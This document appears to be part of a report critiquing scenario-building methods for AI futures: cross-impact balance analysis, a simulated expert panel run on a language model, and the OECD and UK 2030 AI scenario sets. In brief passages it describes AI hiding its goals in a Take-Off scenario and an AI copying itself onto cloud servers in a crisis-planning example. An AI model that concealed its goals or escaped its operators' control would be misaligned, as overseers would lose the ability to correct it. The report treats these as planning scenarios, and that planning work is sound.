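The researchers asked people from AI companies, universities, risk organisations and online forums to score each condition. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. A fast take-off, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes to days, scored highest on impact (88 out of 100) but only 45 on likelihood. An AI arms race scored high on both impact (86) and likelihood (67). Respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to be developed by several leading companies (66) than by a single laboratory or government programme (38).

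These scores are not probabilities, although they often appear as percentages in the paper. For the arrival of high-level AI, the options of within 20 years, in 20–40 years and after more than 40 years scored 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151. The survey was also hard to answer, and Kilian described it as "rather ambiguous" in the comments on *AI Alternative Futures*, his call for participants. Respondents with only basic knowledge of the field disagreed more than experienced ones, and their answers were widely scattered. The results are a rough guide to what worried this group in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known.

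The treatment of dependence is weaker still. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, and planned to work out the links between conditions afterwards. They then scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two scores. For example, human-level AI has a likelihood score of 51 and a competitive take-off has 55, so the pair gets 53. But two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is alone. If the scores were probabilities, the pair could not exceed 51%, and it would be about 28% if the two were independent.

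Averaging also fails to detect contradictions. A slow transition, which takes decades or longer, fits with high-level AI arriving after more than 40 years, and that pair averages 38. A slow transition with high-level AI in under 20 years makes much less sense, yet it averages 37.5. The researchers also calculated correlations from the survey scores, some as high as 0.99. At best, these show which conditions people rated alike, and they are little evidence of whether one condition causes another.

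In a standard morphological analysis, experts would remove such contradictions by checking each pair of conditions. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But their 47 conditions form only 1,081 distinct pairs, so the 1,120 must include repeats or conditions paired with themselves, and the check may have removed very little.

A clustering program then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a future for each:

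- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward and AI advances slowly.
- **Accelerating Change:** a few technology giants develop AI faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** advanced abilities emerge from many connected AI systems.
- **Emergence:** a fast take-off happens outside the West during an arms race.

Grouping by score combines conditions that people rated alike, but similar ratings are not a reason to expect those conditions in the same world. It can also leave out a plausible condition. The competition dimension includes cooperation, isolation, monopoly and an arms race. Isolation appears in the first future, monopoly in the next two and an arms race in the last. Cooperation appears in none of them, although respondents gave it a likelihood of 37, close to the score for a centralised breakthrough, which is part of Emergence. An official who wanted to test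 a plan against successful cooperation on AI could use the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, but not any of these four futures, which were drawn from 15 million combinations.

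## Cross-impact balance analysis: using the links between drivers to select scenarios

In cross-impact balance analysis, the analyst adds up all the influences on each driver before accepting a combination of conditions. The method can therefore account for a pair of conditions that one influence makes unlikely but two others make likely, which a filter like the Centre for Future Generations' cannot record. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. Researchers have since applied it to other subjects, including water supply and childhood obesity. The judgements about these influences come from experts, stakeholders or published studies, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the web page of ZIRIUS, Weimer-Jehle's research institute in Stuttgart.

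Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that people cannot add up these influences in their heads. Ten drivers can influence one another in 90 ways, and in a typical study about half of those influences matter. Psychologists have famously estimated that people can handle about seven interacting items at once, but later research suggests the limit is lower.

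### The rule

Each driver has a few possible states, such as fast or slow. Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores it receives from the chosen states of all the others. The total for state l of driver j is its impact score:

θ_j(l) = Σ C_ij(z_i, l), summed over every other driver i

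Here z_i is the chosen state of driver i, and C_ij(z_i, l) is the score which that state gives to state l of driver j. A driver's impact scores together make up its impact balance. A combination is consistent if every driver is in its highest-scoring state:

θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l) for every driver j and every state l

A tie for the highest score is enough to pass.

The rule can remove nearly all combinations. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives an example in which five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations pass. Everyone is indifferent in one, and in the other Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. The method can therefore reveal a dependence between two drivers that no expert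 has scored.

### Three drivers and eight combinations

A small AI example with invented scores shows the steps. It has three drivers with two states each. Compute and algorithms can grow fast or slowly, and data can be ample or scarce.

| Source | Push towards fast compute | Push towards fast algorithms | Push towards ample data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute | – | +2 | +1 |
| Fast algorithms | +1 | – | +1 |
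| Ample data | +2 | −1 | – |

Reversing the source state reverses the sign, so slow compute gives fast algorithms −2. The target's unfavourable state always gets the same number as its favourable state, with the opposite sign. The −1 reflects the idea that researchers with plenty of data feel less pressure to find methods that use it efficiently.

In the combination of fast compute, fast algorithms and ample data, fast compute receives a support score of 1 + 2 = 3, fast algorithms 2 − 1 = 1, and ample data 1 + 1 = 2. Every driver is in its best-supported state, so the combination passes.

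The table gives the balances for all four combinations with fast compute, in the order compute, algorithms, data. A positive number supports the favourable state.

| Combination | Compute | Algorithms | Data | Unsupported drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast, ample | +3 | +1 | +2 | none |
| fast, fast, scarce | −1 | +3 | +2 | compute, data |
| fast, slow, ample | +1 | +1 | 0 | algorithms |
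| fast, slow, scarce | −3 | +3 | 0 | compute, algorithms |

The four combinations with slow compute mirror these, with every sign reversed, so only fast–fast–ample and slow–slow–scarce pass out of the eight. A planner who used this set would prepare for one scenario in which all three drivers speed up AI progress and one in which all three slow it down.

### One changed score

Now suppose an expert thinks that data scarcity strongly spurs efficient methods, and changes the effect of ample data on algorithms from −1 to −3. In the boom, the effects on algorithms now sum to 2 − 3 = −1, which favours slow progress, so the boom is no longer consistent, and neither is its mirror image, the bust.

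The combination of fast compute, slow algorithms and ample data now passes. Compute still receives +1, which supports fast, algorithms receive −1, which supports slow, and data is tied at 0. The opposite combination of slow compute, fast algorithms and scarce data also passes. Both pass only because a tie is allowed. If the analyst required a clear winner for every driver, none of the eight combinations would pass.

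Changing one judgement has replaced the entire set of scenarios. Compute and algorithms now always move in opposite directions, whereas they rose and fell together in the original set. Policy conclusions can also reverse. If a government caps chips and so fixes compute at slow, the only consistent result with the original scores is slow algorithms and scarce data. With the changed score, it is fast algorithms and scarce data, so the cap appears to speed up algorithmic research.

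An analyst who presented either set without the scores would make it look much more certain than it is. The scores have an advantage over a filter based on discussion because they make the disagreement visible, but only if somebody tests them.

### Testing the scores

The simplest test is to move each score up and down by one point and see what changes. The original example has six scores, so there are 12 tests. In ten of them, the same two combinations pass. In the other two, either the effect of fast compute on algorithms falls from 2 to 1, or the effect of ample data on algorithms falls from −1 to −2. The influences on algorithms then cancel out, and the boom, the bust and both mixed combinations all pass.

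The test shows that the result here depends on the two influences on algorithms, so better evidence about them would help. One is how far compute limits research, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data. Small errors in the scores for compute and data do not change the result.

A second safeguard is to keep combinations that narrowly fail the consistency test. Weimer-Jehle measures a combination's inconsistency by subtracting the score of each driver's chosen state from that driver's highest score and reporting the largest gap. With the original scores, fast–slow–ample has a gap of 2, because fast algorithms score +1 and slow ones −1. The gap is 4 for fast–fast–scarce and 6 for fast–slow–scarce. The combinations with a gap of 2 are exactly those that pass after the change, so an analyst who accepted gaps of up to 2 would have had all four from the start. The 2023 book gives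 thresholds for tolerable inconsistency based on the number of drivers.

Averaging several experts' scores can also hide scenarios that only one expert's scores support. Suppose two experts score the effect of ample data on algorithms as −1 and a third scores it as −3. The average, about −1.7, leaves only the boom and the bust and drops the third expert's scenarios. Running the analysis separately for each expert keeps all four scenarios and shows which experts support each one.

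The mirror images may come from an assumption in the scoring. Weimer-Jehle proves that if reversing a source always reverses its effect, the opposite of every consistent combination is also consistent. Assuming this symmetry halves the number of judgements needed, but it can add scenarios that separate judgements would not support. Suppose that fast compute still gives algorithms +2 but slow compute has no effect on them, perhaps because researchers with few chips find other ways to make progress. With the other scores at their original values, only fast–fast–ample (the boom) and slow–fast–scarce are consistent, and the bust in which everything slows down is ruled out.

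The method also adds influences together, although the inputs to AI training are often complements. Extra compute may do little for a developer with no data left to train on, and a single score for compute cannot show that its effect depends on data. Weimer-Jehle proves that the method can represent any system with a finite number of states, but this may require auxiliary drivers, each of which needs more scores.

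### Consistency and likelihood

The test does not measure probability, so a combination that fails it may still be likely enough to matter. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem for risk assessment, where analysts usually want an estimate that may overstate the risk but never understates it. In the AI example, a regulator who looked only at the boom and the bust would ignore the mixed futures, even if each had a 10% chance.

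In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) criticise the wider family of methods that combine discrete states because the boundaries between states can be arbitrary, the number of judgements grows quickly, and there is no agreed way to choose the final scenarios. They propose treating each driver as a continuous quantity and estimating one correlation for each pair of drivers. Ten drivers then need 45 correlations, whereas a full cross-impact matrix with three states per driver needs 810 scores.

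Their approach takes less work, and forecasters can later check its assumptions against events. But a correlation cannot show whether a cap on chips would slow progress in algorithms, whereas cross-impact scores are at least an attempt to estimate that effect. The extra judgements are probably worth the effort for a planner who wants to compare policies, as long as there are few drivers.

### A self-supporting state is not a dated path

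The consistency rule identifies combinations of driver states that could last, but not when or how they would arise. Analysts can find these combinations by starting from any combination, switching each unsupported driver to its best-supported state, and repeating until nothing changes. The order in which the drivers change depends on the search rule, so the steps do not simulate history.

Starting from fast–fast–scarce with the original AI scores, a search that switches all unsupported drivers at once goes to slow–fast–ample, then fast–slow–ample, and finally the boom. If only the least-supported driver switches at each step, the search reaches the boom in one step, by switching data. Both rules give the same set of consistent combinations, but only on the first route does compute switch to slow and back to fast.

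A short-lived future can also matter. Fast–fast–scarce fails with both versions of the scores, but compute and algorithms could keep growing fast for two or three years after developers ran short of text, while companies spent money they had already raised. A government might have to act during those years.

Some systems cycle between states and never reach a stable combination. For example, fast compute growth might make electricity scarce, which slows compute growth until the power supply recovers and growth speeds up again. None of the four combinations of compute growth (fast or slow) and electricity (scarce or ample) is consistent, so a list of consistent scenarios would be empty, although the search would find the cycle. Such a list could also omit a boom and crash in AI investment, so analysts should report cycles along with the stable combinations.

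*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) proposes extending the method to more than one period. Ross and Ross (2026) also add dates in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, where they replace the human experts with a language model.

### Germany's energy transition with simulated experts

To develop scenarios for Germany's energy system up to 2050, Ross and Ross had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one agreed answer on every item.

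The panel chose 15 drivers, including policy stringency, renewables deployment, the role of hydrogen, technology costs, grid development and public acceptance. Each driver has three possible states, which gives 3^15, or about 14.3 million, combinations. Each driver can influence the 14 others, and each of those links has nine pairs of states, so the panel had to supply 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

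Ross and Ross then ran the analysis 10,000 times. In each run, a program drew new scores around the panel's values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 where confidence was highest and 1.5 where it was lowest. The spread grew by half between 2025 and 2050. At each of six dates, five years apart, the program adjusted the drivers until their states supported one another, and the sequence of states formed a pathway. The program also added two kinds of shock. One changed the scores at random, and the other temporarily pushed drivers towards particular states. Part of each push carried over to the next date.

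Confidence ratings make a large difference in the three-driver AI example. With the same standard deviations and independent, normally distributed errors, the boom would be consistent in only about half of the draws if every score had the lowest rating, and in nearly all of them if every score had the highest.

By 2050, more of the German study's pathways were on course for net-zero emissions than earlier in the period, because the panel had scored progress in policy, renewables and grids as favouring that state. Strict policy and high renewables deployment tended to occur together. Ten simulated stakeholders, including one from industry and one from civil society, then compared four candidate pathways and chose one. Three more simulated experts turned the chosen pathway into numbers for energy models, such as carbon prices.

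The chosen pathway reaches net zero with little hydrogen. This is weak evidence about Germany's prospects, since the stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. The dates are also less informative than they look, because policy becomes strict in 2045 through a random draw. Policy stringency is one of the drivers that change between dates with probabilities set by the panel. The storyline describes a decisive shift in 2035, but in the account of the numbers, emissions fall sharply after policy tightens in 2045. Ross and Ross warn that a consistent pathway can still make an awkward story.

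### How well the study tested its panel

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its validation consists mainly of openness and stress tests. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a reader can trace every score back to the argument for it. Most human workshops are much less well documented. But the transcripts show only the reasons the model gave, which can be wrong even when they are fluent. When language models drafted the RAND review, they cited papers that did not exist.

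The random shocks test whether the results survive errors in the scores, but only if those errors are mostly unrelated. In any combination, each driver receives 14 scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the model makes the same error on all 14, the standard deviation of the sum is 4.2. A model that was generally too optimistic about renewables could therefore produce results that looked robust but were badly wrong.

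The confidence bands around the pathway shares do not cover this risk either. They reflect only sampling uncertainty, which is at most about ±1 percentage point with 10,000 runs.

Ross and Ross show that a language model can complete the whole procedure, from choosing drivers to producing inputs for an energy model. They report no comparison with a human panel, so the study does not establish that the language model's scores are as good as those of energy experts.

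### Whether language models can stand in for experts

Human panels are a modest standard for simulated panels to beat. They are usually small and hand-picked, dominant members can sway them, and dissent often goes unrecorded. They are also expensive, which limits how many drivers a project can include. A simulated panel can produce a new set of judgments in days, and analysts can rerun it with different instructions as often as they like.

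Five characters played by one model are much closer to one expert than to five, because they share the same training and blind spots. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence. Ross and Ross suggest having different models play the different experts. That would probably help somewhat, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Requiring consensus is a separate problem, because it can remove the minority view that would have produced a different set of scenarios.

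A fair trial would give a human panel and a simulated panel the same drivers and states, have them score independently, and compare the resulting scenarios as well as the scores. In the AI example, two panels could agree on five of the six scores and still have no scenarios in common. Trials on past events would be harder to interpret because the model's training data may include the outcomes.

A further difficulty for AI scenarios is that the published evidence conflicts on the influences that matter most. A model asked how strongly compute limits algorithmic research can summarise that conflict or pick a side, but it has no private measurements to settle it. Researchers at AI companies may have some. A sensible approach for now would be to let a model draft the scores and its reasons, vary all the scores to find the few that change which scenarios survive, and spend the human experts' time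 on those. In the three-driver example, the experts would have to judge two of the six scores.

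## The OECD and UK government scenarios for 2030

Two scenario sets for governments came out in 2026. Both rely on written judgement, whereas GATE uses equations and cross-impact analysis uses scores. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February, has four scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has five scenarios, which also differ in who controls AI, how safe it is and how widely people use it. GO-Science's earlier set for 2030, made in 2023, can be compared with nearly three years of events.

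### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD offers its scenarios as a baseline for analysing how AI might develop and what effects it might have. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) based them on research up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts, and foresight exercises such as mapping the drivers of progress. They also extrapolated time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

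| Scenario | Compute, algorithms and data | Rule for task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Scaling stops paying off, hits limits or loses its funding, and no major new methods appear | Doubles once, then stays the same | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Bottlenecks limit compute and data, and methods improve gradually | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
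| Progress Continues | Compute and data grow on trend, and either scaling keeps working or new methods take over | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Scaling continues, with breakthroughs and growing help from AI itself | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

The starting point for software is a task of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

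7 × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g) months

In the roughly five years to mid-2030, the formula allows about five doublings when g is 1.3, about eight at a constant pace, and about 16 when g is 0.9. With g at 0.9, an infinite number of doublings would take only 70 months, so the formula implies unlimited task lengths by 2031. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the Progress Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

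A "day" here is 24 hours of work. The paper doubles the length of a 741-minute science task and lists the result as one day. The 24 days in Progress Continues are therefore 576 hours, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks, but the storyline describes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

Hobbs and colleagues described what AI could do in each scenario using the OECD's nine AI capability indicators, which AI researchers and psychologists helped develop. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

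| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
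| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical, and no formula connects them to compute or data. They give officials a common vocabulary, so a labour ministry can see that robotics lags behind office skills in every scenario. But the scale is coarse, and the Progress Stalls scenario describes AI much like that of 2025 yet uses the scores of late 2024, so a year of improvement does not change the scores.

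No indicator falls from one scenario to the next faster one, so the four scenarios form a single scale from slow to fast progress. Each scenario also has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In Forgetful AI, for instance, progress continues but poor memory holds back social skills and problem solving. The variants do not separate the effects of compute, algorithms and data.

### What the OECD's experts and evidence support

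Eight of the nine experts work at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none works for a company that builds leading models. The interviewers asked what AI would be able to do by 2030 and whether its abilities would improve together, but they did not ask directly about compute, algorithms or data.

The experts expected performance in line with the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. They all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could surpass people by 2030, while others doubted that it would match them even within decades. They had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

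Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. That is a good reason to keep all four in a stress test, but it does not make them equally likely. An official who has to divide a budget among them has only one guide to their likelihood, which is that the middle two are closest to what nine people expected.

The evidence on inputs is more specific than the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that compute and data could keep growing on trend until about 2030, which would allow a training run with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a run might need about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the roughly 20 that all American data centres were using. They also report that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about 10x a year. Total training compute grows only about 4x a year, so growth in reasoning compute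 would have to slow once it made up most of the total, perhaps in 2026.

They also cite conflicting research on whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute, but the scenarios do not separate futures where they can from futures where they can't. Each scenario lists alternative causes and then describes one version of 2030. In Progress Stalls, larger models might stop getting better, developers might run out of compute or data, or investors might leave. Chips would be plentiful in some of these futures and scarce in others, and a government deciding whether to buy its own chips would need to know which to expect.

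### GO-Science's five worlds

GO-Science starts from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
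| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open-weight models are about as good as closed ones. A high score for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations use AI cautiously. The technology is similar in Open Frontier, but conflict disrupts the supply of chips, businesses turn to cheap open models, and cyberattacks outpace defences. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most of that work and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market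 and British unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, outperforms experts and hides its goals during an arms race.

GO-Science made its first set of scenarios by combining the extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 candidates. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. It used the same general approach for the update. Many of the published scores are 2, 3 or 4, so the finished scenarios are not simply combinations of extremes.

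GO-Science also describes how the uncertainties affect one another. For example, it expects higher capability to reduce security, because safety measures tend to lag behind, and to reduce cooperation by encouraging arms races. These are only tendencies, so a scenario can depart from them. Augmented Growth has more capable AI than Slow Burn but also better security and much more cooperation, because serious incidents have led governments to act. This flexibility lets GO-Science include a fairly good future, but without a cross-impact matrix, readers cannot check which influences outweighed which.

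### A shared baseline and its risks

GO-Science wants the whole British government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. This should keep departments such as the Treasury and the education department from unknowingly planning for incompatible futures. Twelve departments and the AI Security Institute took part in the workshops. The scenarios leave out any future action by the UK government, so that departments can add a policy and see how it performs.

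The disadvantage is that every department then has the same blind spots. GO-Science partly compensates by asking departments to test their plans against shocks as well, including the failure of a policy they expected to work. It also encourages them to write versions of the scenarios for their own fields.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already done so. It treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. That made sense for its main question of how the health system should deploy and govern advanced AI. But a hospital plan that depends on AI to fill staff shortages could work in all three scenarios and still fail if AI turns out less capable than they assume.

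### Varying speed or varying several conditions

The OECD's single scale of AI progress works well for questions about timing. An education ministry can use it to ask which reforms would be useful even if progress stalls, and which make sense only if AI can soon do most office work. The paper has much less on who owns AI, who loses work or whether governments cooperate, so it cannot show how two futures with equally capable AI might differ.

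The UK set contains two such pairs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3. Each pair shows how similar technology could lead to very different results for workers. But all five other scores also differ within each pair, so the cause is unclear. Unemployment might be higher in Transformation Economy because two companies control the market, because adoption is faster, or because international cooperation has collapsed.

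No other scenario has AI as capable as Take-Off's, and Take-Off also has the worst security and the least cooperation, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger comes from the technology and how much from the arms race. A sixth scenario with equally capable AI and strong cooperation would help separate the two, particularly for officials deciding whether an international agreement is worthwhile.

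The two sets are also less independent than they look. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the outside experts GO-Science thanks for reviews and advice. Their descriptions of what AI can do overlap closely, and a sentence about robots in Take-Off is almost identical to one in Progress Accelerates. The OECD also says that its paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, whose writers had commented on the paper. Agreement among the three publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams.

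### The 2023 set with hindsight

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of work for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly, and warned that parts of the scenario set might soon be out of date. The table lists GO-Science's scores for the five scenarios, starting with the three in which access is restricted.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
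|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The 2026 update kept all five uncertainties under slightly different names. It separated labour displacement from use as a sixth uncertainty, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. It also moved constraints on AI from access to capability. Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are now combined in a single capability score, so that score does not show whether one of them is growing while another is short.

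GO-Science also redefined the scales relative to the present. A capability score of 1 in 2026 means AI that writes nearly all code and works as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks. In AI Disappoints, the same score meant AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. So the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly, although the combinations within each set can.

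The older scenarios describe 2030, so events up to 2026 are only a partial test, but they did well on the broad direction. In four of the five, AI is fairly or very capable, and the length of the software tasks AI could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In Knife's Edge, AI spreads rapidly through the economy, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. No scenario scored above 3 for cooperation, which fits the growing rivalry between the US and China.

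The set partly matched the later rise of Chinese open-weight models, which began with DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Two scenarios had widely available models, and in the Wild West scenario, authoritarian states ran some of the systems. But both scenarios combined open access with poor safety, while the other three combined restricted access with good safety. The correlation between the openness and safety scores is −0.94, so a department using the set could not separate the effects of open access from those of unsafe AI.

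No scenario in the 2023 set combined concentrated control with poor safety, but events soon showed that the two can occur together. In 2025 Anthropic, whose models are closed, reported that AI had automated 80–90% of a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign that used its Claude model. In the new set, the Take-Off scenario combines concentrated control with poor safety, and the correlation between the control and safety scores is only −0.18.

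GO-Science also deliberately left any largely favourable scenario out of the 2023 set, to give policymakers problems to solve. Augmented Growth fills that gap, and can be used to test whether a government is ready to benefit from a good outcome. A government that plans only for bad outcomes may fail to invest in the skills and power supply it would need.

However, the update dropped two combinations. The earlier scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined highly capable AI with both open access and little use. In the 2026 set, open models match the best closed ones only in the scenario with the lowest capability score, and every scenario with more capable AI also has high adoption. GO-Science itself gives reasons to keep both combinations. It estimates that open models currently trail closed ones by only about three months, and it accepts that law, culture or a lack of trust could keep adoption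 low even if AI becomes very capable.

### Combinations of drivers in the two current sets

The table compares the storylines by what happens to compute, algorithms, data and their funding. "Possible cause" means the OECD paper lists the condition as one of several explanations but doesn't develop it separately.

| Combination | OECD | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms and data all keep growing | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, although compute and data become tight |
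| Inputs keep growing and AI speeds up AI research | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |
| Scarce compute is the main reason for slower progress | Possible cause of Stalls or Slows | Open Frontier |
| Compute is plentiful but methods stop improving | Possible cause of Stalls | Left out |
| Data runs short while compute is plentiful | Possible cause of Stalls or Slows | Left out; Slow Burn combines short data with short compute |
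| Algorithms improve rapidly while compute is scarce | Left out | Left out |
| Investment falls sharply | Possible cause of Stalls or Slows | A temporary market correction in Slow Burn and Open Frontier |
| Governments slow AI on purpose | Possible cause of Stalls or Slows | Left out |

Neither set includes a scenario with rapid algorithmic progress under scarce compute. Compute keeps growing in both of the OECD's faster scenarios. In the UK set, Augmented Growth comes closest, because companies have to ration their use of AI. But developers in that scenario still scale up training, and the shortage reduces the gains from automated research. The missing combination would matter to any government hoping to slow a rival by restricting its chips, because the policy would fail if the rival's algorithms kept improving rapidly anyway. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether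 such progress is possible under scarce compute.

Like the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, the UK set includes an early fall in investment. Valuations drop in 2028, many start-ups fail and business investment contracts. But the market has mostly recovered by 2030, and chips are also in short supply in both scenarios, so a department cannot use the set to study a loss of funding by itself.

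### Both sets against the evidence from 2026

In the OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, AI levels off at tasks of about 4 hours. GO-Science reports that METR's measurements for software engineering had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared.

That also outpaced both of the OECD's faster extrapolations. If the 137 minutes date from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a constant seven-month doubling time reaches 12 hours after about 17 months, and the accelerating version after about 16. The actual figure took six months. The paper also gives GPT-5's task length as 217 minutes in one place, but even from there, the constant trend would have needed a year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during this period. Progress could still plateau at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until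 2027 and then stop.

GO-Science published later and had the newer figure, but its account of the trend is inconsistent. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months implies a doubling about every three months, while its summary of the evidence gives a doubling time of seven months. If progress continued from 12 hours in February 2026, AI could do tasks of a working month (about 167 hours) in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. In Augmented Growth, which GO-Science describes as continued progress, AI does tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030. On this one measure, continuing at either rate would take AI well beyond a month by then.

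GO-Science warns against relying on this measure, since it covers tidy software tasks at a success rate of only 50%. Naam's figures support the warning, as they show that progress on real research tasks at OpenAI lagged behind METR's trend. Progress on real work may therefore still be on one of the slower paths.

The gap is clearer at the fast end, where neither set develops a future in which a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. The AI Futures Project forecast in November that this would probably happen, though it may well be wrong. In Take-Off, AI first outperforms experts in 2029, and the OECD mentions a 2027 arrival only as an alternative calculation.

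The UK set also has no slowdown before 2028. Until then, its five scenarios differ little in how fast AI improves, so they give a department very little variety to test a two-year programme against. Adding one scenario with a take-off in 2027 and another with a plateau starting in 2026 or 2027 would fix this without changing the six uncertainties.

### Representative sets for crisis planning

The gaps matter most when governments prepare for emergencies, because governments may have no time to build what is missing once one begins. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments should therefore prepare for a broad, representative set of AI crises instead of the few they consider most likely. They cite the UK's risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did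 not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The UK's national risk assessment also excludes new risks that lie more than two years ahead or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

Planners using this method list what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, such as ordering a cloud company to shut down an AI that had copied itself onto the company's servers. They then look for abilities that help in many scenarios, so the mix of scenarios largely determines which abilities they pick. Of the 15 planning scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA used, 12 involved terrorism. A measure that worked only against terrorism would therefore have helped in 80% of the scenarios, four times as many as a measure that worked against everything else.

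To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues choose their axes in advance and look for a scenario in every combination. They cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the use of AI in biology, and its use in cyberattacks. Each has three yes-or-no axes, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether many people have access to the technology. That should give 4 × 2^3 = 32 scenarios, although their full matrix has 28.

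Such a set is representative in that it covers the chosen conditions evenly, regardless of how likely they are. It still depends on judgements about what matters. Where several scenarios fit the same combination, the researchers prefer the more severe one. They also acknowledge that counting every scenario equally is a form of weighting, and that another team would choose different axes.

So far they have rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. If a larger trial confirms this result, governments could start on both before agreeing which AI risks are most likely.

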